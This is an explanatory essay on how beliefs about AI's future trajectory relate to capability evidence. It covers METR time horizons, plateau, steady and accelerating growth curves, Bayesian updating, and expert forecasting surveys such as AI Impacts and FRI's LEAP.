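# How beliefs about the future course of AI relate to evidence about its capabilities

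## Trajectories, capabilities and how both are described

In 2025 the median expert on a large forecasting panel gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On November 21, 2026, the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician had found the proof with the help of the AI model Claude.

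People disagree much more about the future course of AI than about its test scores. The leaders of AI companies have said that systems able to rival people at most intellectual work are two to five years away, while the researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Others doubt that present methods will ever produce such systems. These beliefs influence how people spend money, choose careers and write laws, so it matters how well they fit measurements of AI capabilities and whether they change when the measurements do. Judging this requires defining a few terms, because people use the same words for different things when they argue about AI.

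### Three possible trajectories

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. A trajectory is the path of AI capabilities over time, and most arguments about the future assume it has one of three simple shapes.

On a plateau, gains shrink until new systems barely improve on old ones. AI research has gone through slumps before, called winters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, lists a technical limit, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another winter.

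Steady growth usually means growth at a constant percentage rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks these systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. On an ordinary chart, this growth curves sharply upward, which is easy to mistake for an increase in the rate.

Acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time after that update as roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. That is faster than the old trend, but it is harder to tell whether the pace is still rising or has settled at a new steady rate.

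One reason to expect AI progress to accelerate is that AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors. AI-driven acceleration is the part of any speed-up that comes from this help. The closest look at it from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes its main finding as being that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, by a factor of two. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even people who saw the redacted material could interpret much of it in more than one way.

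### Capability, adoption, economic effect and risk

All three trajectories concern only capability, which is distinct from adoption, economic effect and risk. Adoption is how widely people use AI systems. Economic effect is how that use changes output, jobs and wages. Risk is the harm that could follow and how likely it is. People who make confident claims about "where AI is going" often move from one of these to another without evidence for the step.

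The electrification of American factories shows that a technology can work and be adopted long before it has a large economic effect. Someone who correctly expected electric motors to work, and manufacturers to install them, would still have been badly wrong to expect a quick rise in productivity. In the studies that Sarma and colleagues cite, gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They draw a parallel with AI, where a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. The lag need not be as long for AI, because software spreads over existing networks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

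Forecasts of adoption therefore need evidence of their own, because test scores can't confirm or refute them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median of its 339 experts expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who spoke to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the panel, compared capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Mayland expected driverless taxis to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%, and attributed the difference to the slow work of expanding city by city and dealing with each set of regulations.

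AI may become dangerous well before it affects productivity. A system that can find weaknesses in software, for example, may do serious damage while only a handful of people have access to it. Sarma and colleagues note that several leading AI companies therefore tie their safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities, rather than waiting for AI to become generally intelligent.

### How researchers measure capability

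The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or office work, and the score may be the share a system gets right or a verdict against some standard. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

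A benchmark score means little to anyone who has not seen the tasks. The time horizon expresses difficulty in a more familiar unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the procedure runs as follows. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time grows, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

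p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h the chance is one half, whatever the value of b. To reach an 80% chance the task must be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b), which can be a great deal shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50% and only about 70 minutes at 80%.

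By November 2026 the leading models had gone well past that. Faisal reports that recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model usually spends much less than a week on such a task. At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

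A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It lets researchers compare models from different years when no single test can, since early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second at 164. The points have meaning only within the index, and the overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. Both were among the six models that fell short of the employee standard in Hong's test.

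Equal steps on any of these scales are not necessarily equally hard, which limits what we can prove from a trend line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### Timelines and the meaning of AGI

A timeline is a person's probabilities for when AI will reach a defined milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but studies define it differently. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on the market, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no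 more than five times as much as human labor. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics but not the ability to complete long projects. As of February 2026, Metaculus users gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, while FRI's experts gave even odds by 2050. The gap is partly due to who answered and partly due to the definitions.

Even the 2050 figure is a compressed version of what the experts said. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists at some point before 2100. Supposing that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the "supposing" and leaves chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the date of truly even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because each figure is a median across many people.)

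The median of a timeline is the date with half the probability on either side. People often mistake it for the most likely year, which can be quite different. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters estimated when an AI working independently would solve one of the prize problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. They put 26.5% on a date before 2030, with the median at December 2035 and the 75% point at August 2045. The question opened in October 2024, so the first quarter of the probability covers little more than five years, the second about six and the third almost ten. Probability per year is therefore highest at the start, and the single most likely year is probably before 2030, several years earlier than the median. Many timelines have this shape, because a milestone can be delayed by decades but cannot arrive earlier than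 today. Someone whose median is ten years away may therefore have good reason to prepare for the milestone to arrive in three.

### What it means for a belief to track evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose someone gives acceleration a 20% chance and steady growth 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. A new model then doubles the record time horizon within four months. If such a jump had a 60% chance under acceleration and a 20% chance under steady growth, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability of acceleration rises from 20% to about 43%. A second jump with the same ratio, independent of the first, would raise it to about 69%. But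 if the first jump was equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the probability of acceleration should stay at 20%.

A belief tracks evidence when it changes as evidence arrives, by about as much as the likelihood ratio warrants, and predicts later results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an unusually clear case, because Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had recorded numerical forecasts beforehand. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast for that date was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative.

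The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An estimate that imprecise is nearly as probable under moderate progress as under fast progress, so on its own it justified only some change in belief. Later evidence did support the direction of the change. The work-week estimate from November, based on a task set that includes longer tasks, is close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance of passing.

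One outcome rarely shows whether a belief was reasonable. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so telling a poor forecaster from an unlucky one takes many forecasts, graded by a rule such as the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). The experts' 20.4% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem is also hard to judge because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

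Mayland, one of the panel's superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions), gave a 2% chance for 2027, because of the waiting period, and 40% for 2030. FRI reports that he thought the same rule might explain why the other forecasts for 2030 were so much lower than his. Some of the experts may have judged the mathematics well but doubted that a solution would meet the publication rules in time. Two of the seven problems could now count, since OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, two months before the Riemann proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). For either to count by the end of 2030, it has to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028.

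## Why the same measurements fit several trajectories

Early on, growth that will soon level off looks almost the same as growth that will continue for years. Because the curves themselves have similar shapes at that stage, better tests can shorten the period of doubt but cannot remove it.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Steady growth follows an exponential curve, while growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. If K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the date on which the curve reaches half its ceiling, the logistic curve is

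L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Long before the date m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve practically coincides with the exponential

E(t) = K × e^(r(t − m))

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The exponential is only 11% higher when the logistic curve is at 10% of its ceiling, a third higher at 25%, and twice as high at 50%. Between the 10% and 50% points, the exponential grows ninefold, or a little over three doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that takes about 13 months, during which an observer trying to tell the curves apart has to detect a gap that grows from 11% to 100%.

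Published error bars can be wide enough to fit both logistic and exponential growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. If growth were logistic and this model stood at exactly half the ceiling, an exponential fitted to the early part of that curve would have predicted 640 minutes, which is inside the interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper bound was more than five times the estimate, so even a model at 80% of the ceiling would have been compatible with unbroken exponential growth.

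Error bars on single models make the problem look worse than it is. METR tests its models on largely the same tasks, so much of the error is common to all of them. If the human times for those tasks are all 50% too long, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error as large as the typical spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be distorted if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to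 check this.

### A plateau that did not arrive

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue for a plateau. METR had fitted an exponential to similar data and reported an R² of 0.98, which means that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. They found that the curve's midpoint had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

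That comparison favors the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing errors in minutes, whereas METR had minimized errors in the logarithm of minutes, where predicting 8 minutes instead of 4 is as bad as predicting 180 instead of 90. When errors are measured in minutes, the few most recent models almost entirely determine which curve fits best. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both points and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, without ruling out exponential growth.

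Later models have ruled out that curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and METR's estimates for models from around June 2025 were roughly 95 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling was probably not far above three hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at nearly five hours. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a work week. METR gives this weakness as a reason for not fitting logistic curves. When the data cover only the left side of the S, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

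The paper's second model is harder to refute. It treats capability as the product of two components, each following its own logistic curve. One is the base model, which improves with more data and size. The other is reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. In a simplified version with many components that level off one after another, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number that have not yet leveled off, so the total can keep growing fast long after the first component has leveled off.

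This forecast was too low as well. Starting from METR's original estimate of 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, even a seven-month doubling time would have given only about nine and a half hours a year later, and a flattening curve would have given less. But a supporter of the component model can reply that a new component has arrived since. Ge and colleagues themselves say the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, and that answering this takes knowledge of the field, which no curve fitted to past horizons can supply.

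Fast trajectories are just as hard to tell apart. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. These times add up to 40 months, when the formula reaches infinity, so something must interrupt real growth before then. Now suppose the doubling times shrink slightly more slowly, as four months divided by 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on, which gives 4 months, 3.64, 3.33 and 3.08. The sum of these times has no limit, so growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite on any date. After four doublings, which take more than a year, the two paths are nine days apart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis of feedback loops in which AI improves AI, concludes that if measured values fall near the border between these two kinds of growth, it will be extremely hard to determine the later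 behavior from data.

### How doubling times compound

Small differences in the growth rate have little effect for months but a large effect after two years. The table compares doubling times of seven months (the old figure), four months, and 3.6 months (Faisal's recent figure).

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
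| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 102-fold |

The seven-month and four-month doubling trends differ by a factor of about 1.6 after six months, well inside the error bars for a single model, and by a factor of six after two years. A horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, would grow to a work year of 2,000 hours in a little over three years if it doubled every seven months, and in less than two years if it doubled every four.

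### Why people recognize a change of trend late

The time horizon has probably grown faster since the start of 2024 than before. This view took about two years to become standard among the people who follow the numbers most closely.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reported a headline doubling time of seven months. Recent progress may already have been faster, but the evidence for that came from only a handful of models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress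 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

There was also a credible argument that the faster pace would fade. Much of the speedup came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Companies had begun with small amounts of this training, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Once it took up a large share of that computing power, it could grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the faster progress after 2024 was a one-time burst, and the long-run trend was a better guide to future progress.

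In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for recent models fell by about a fifth, from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024 and from 165 days to 131 for those released since 2023. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to use the old estimates for models from before 2023. The new results strengthened the case for a faster trend, but they also showed how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

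In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. They cited METR's revised trend, new models that continued the faster trend, which was by then more than two years old, and a closer analysis of the existing data.

A simple calculation suggests that they were not especially slow. Suppose eight leading models appear each year, evenly spaced, and each estimate scatters around the true trend by a factor of about 1.5. After six months, the standard error of the fitted growth rate is larger than the difference between the rates implied by seven-month and four-month doubling times. After a year, the difference is about twice the standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. This calculation makes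 the favorable assumptions that the tasks stay the same and that the start date of the new trend is known. Under the same assumptions, telling a four-month doubling time from a 3.6-month one takes about two and a half years, by which time the horizon would have grown more than 180-fold.

The evidence for the faster trend is much better now than it was in early 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about 60 minutes. By November 2026 the horizon had reached about 40 hours, so it doubled at least every four months for 21 months. This rate is approximate because the two figures come from different task sets. But if the doubling time had returned to seven months, the horizon would have been about eight hours, and no plausible error in the tasks explains a fivefold gap.

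### What test scores miss

Saturation is the best-known problem. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can't register further improvement, and progress appears to stop. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR encountered a form of this problem in 2026. Of the 228 tasks in its January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those; the other times were estimates. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Here, saturation produced a huge upper error bar instead of a false plateau. Kinniment and colleagues raised the limit in November with much longer tasks, but timing people costs the most on those tasks.

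Steady progress can also look like a surge or a slowdown, depending on the scale used for the score. If a model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) rise at a constant rate, its score takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, and slightly longer to climb from 1% to 10%. The score therefore gains 9 points, then 40, then another 40, and then slows near the top, even though the log-odds rise at the same rate throughout. In METR's formula, too, the log-odds of success on any given task rise at a constant rate while the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Forecasters' misses on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show how difficult such scores are to predict.

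A similar effect can make small gains look large. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and others showing that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that rises to about 138 steps. Observers can therefore describe the same change as a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy or a doubling of task length.

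Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes from examples like these that we cannot say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Either claim would need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that capability has no such scale, so scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Mathematics supports this argument, since any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line if we stretch the vertical axis suitably. The objection applies less to the time horizon, because hours of human work matter in their own right. An employer who wants to hand over a two-day task cares whether a model can do two-day tasks. The objection still holds for claims about intelligence or ability in general, and for any inference from hours of work to some underlying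 quantity.

Fithian analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a model that improves at a constant pace will move through that range quickly and then seem to slow down. Leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may be due to this flat range. The flat range can't explain the growth since February 2025, because that growth began at about an hour.

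Sarma and colleagues write that researchers have found test material in the training data of models across widely used benchmarks. Training on tasks that only resemble the test is harder to detect. Even without leaked answers, training may favor benchmark tasks, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. METR changed its tasks in January, adding 73 new ones, which offers a modest check. If recent models had merely learned the old tasks, their estimates should have fallen. Instead, the estimates rose by 7% to 55% for all five models released since February 2025 that METR re-estimated. That counts against narrow memorization, but it is weak evidence of skill on different kinds of work, because the new tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones.

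Models do much worse on other kinds of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In its November tests, which Newsroom America summarizes, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks too. METR rated evaluation designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But a doubling time can't be calculated from ratings with only three or four grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

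The largest published gap is between test tasks and the work that AI companies do themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's models in September could do tasks of only about 12 minutes at that reliability. Hong found that the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index failed to meet an employee standard, which also suggests a gap between test scores and performance at work.

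Some of the gap comes from the choice of an 80% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 10 times the 80% horizon. This factor equals 4^(1/b), where b is the steepness of METR's curve, so b was about 0.6. In ordinary work, success depends less on a task's length and more on missing information or unclear instructions, so b is probably smaller. If b were 0.3, the factor would be about 100. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks were impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could score above 80%. A company's long-time employees would also need less time for a task than METR's contractors, who start with no background, and that shortens the horizon for the same work.

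Whether the gap is growing matters more for the trajectory than how large it is. If models were always 33 times worse on real work, the doubling time would be the same on real work as on benchmarks, and real work would lag by a little under two years at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A widening gap would be a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's trend to predict economic change. But four months is only about one doubling at the fast rate, so the slope over that period is weak evidence.

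### How far to trust the trend

The argument for extrapolation rests mainly on its track record. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, through several changes in how companies build models, and METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. Reanalysis also changes the doubling time much less than it changes the horizons themselves. People who predicted a slowdown in 2025 or 2026 were wrong, as were those who expected the doubling time to stay at seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues grant that the trend has flaws but call it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

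Other kinds of data offer some support. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They made estimates using the time horizon, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement is encouraging, but less so than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same three people chose the inputs. Lifland expected the milestone more than two years later than Kokotajlo did.

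One argument against extrapolation is that the trend does not show when it will end. Ge and colleagues are right that a series of breakthroughs looks like a law of growth until the breakthroughs stop. Lifland and colleagues also name two "huge weaknesses" of their time-horizon method. First, it is unclear what horizon would correspond to replacing programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Second, people disagree strongly about how much growth should speed up as models improve, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

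Extrapolating the trend by one or two doublings is well supported for software tasks with clear success criteria. Going from a work week to a work year takes between five and six doublings, over which a logistic curve can change from practically exponential to nearly flat. A forecast for office work in general also needs a trend for the gap between tests and ordinary tasks, and the data on that gap cover only a few months.

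### Observations that would separate the trajectories

A plateau would show up late in the scores. When the horizon reaches half its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened from four months to eight. A year of new models might reveal the change, but by then only one more doubling remains. Signs of a plateau could appear earlier in the inputs. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power one of the more predictable parts of AI forecasting, because they follow from hardware economics and investment. If companies cut their chip orders, the effect on models would follow months later. Weaker returns would also be visible, as a widening gap between growth in computing power and growth in the horizon. If the obstacle came from the methods themselves, neither sign would appear beforehand.

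Acceleration and a new steady rate produce curves that take years to separate, so researchers have to look at causes to distinguish them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages: better AI provides more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Recent progress has strengthened Davidson's belief in the first stage much more than in the second. AI has sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, though a shortage could still slow progress later. The most useful evidence would be whether research keeps speeding up at a company whose computing power grows no faster than before.

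Setting a threshold in advance also helps, because it keeps people from reinterpreting the result afterwards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's safety policy, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed it, based on METR's estimate that progress was about double the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. The lower half of the range falls short of the threshold, so the estimate is not precise enough to establish that Anthropic crossed it.

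The easiest question to settle soon may be whether gains carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI and Google could publish their internal time horizons every few months on a fixed sample of tasks, at 50% as well as 80% success. If those horizons doubled every seven months or more slowly while METR's doubled every four, about a year of data should show the difference.

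## What experts, forecasters and the public say they expect

Measurements of AI capabilities fit several future trajectories, so anyone who expects a particular one is relying partly on judgment. Surveys are the main record of those judgments, but a seemingly trivial change of wording has moved researchers' forecasts by decades.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI research venues, offered them payment, and received 2,778 responses, according to its *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that worries about risk would have less influence on who replied. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, which let the group ask about the same thing in several ways.

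The best-known survey question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The survey a year earlier had forecast a 50% chance by 2060. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI Impacts widened its pool of respondents from two publication venues to six.

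The year 2047 is a calculated result, not a typical answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves' probabilities for each future year, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers. When AI Impacts asked people directly how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. The mean was 1,310 years because a few people entered very large numbers. Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, since no probability can exceed 100%.

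AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and published the results in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in the same year that the survey results were published. The researchers answered when companies had only just begun to train models explicitly to reason, so their answers are weak evidence of what they expect now.

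### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 AI Impacts instead asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a 50% date of 2116 from the 774 responses, 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task also beats them at every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions are about what machines could do, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap.

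AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Adamczewski's tables let readers compare the median answers.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
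| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned people one of two forms of a question about the same milestone. One form asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and the median answer was 20 years, or about 2043. The other asked for the chance within a given number of years, and the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, or about 2063. Consistent answers would give the same date in both forms, and because the forms were assigned at random, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

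It is unclear why occupations seem so much harder to automate than tasks. An occupation may bring to mind duties that people wouldn't list as tasks, such as taking responsibility for a decision or keeping a client's trust. People may also picture a surgeon more vividly than "every task", and so think of more ways a machine could fail. Either way, many respondents probably had no settled date in mind before being asked for one.

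Adamczewski found evidence that people have quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, which makes researchers as a group seem more confident of early arrival than they were. Adamczewski's summary merges the two questions and uses medians instead of means. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter putting the chance below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%. On occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of 50% would match very few respondents' views.

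Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its survey wording almost identical from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for both milestones moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to the form of the question. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events like a lightning strike as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

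### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. Tetlock and Karger designed it to quantify the views of experts and the public, and to find out why people hold them. The 339 experts at its launch in 2025 consisted of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers FRI weights to match the US population. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Most questions have answers that anyone can look up later, so FRI can score the forecasts.

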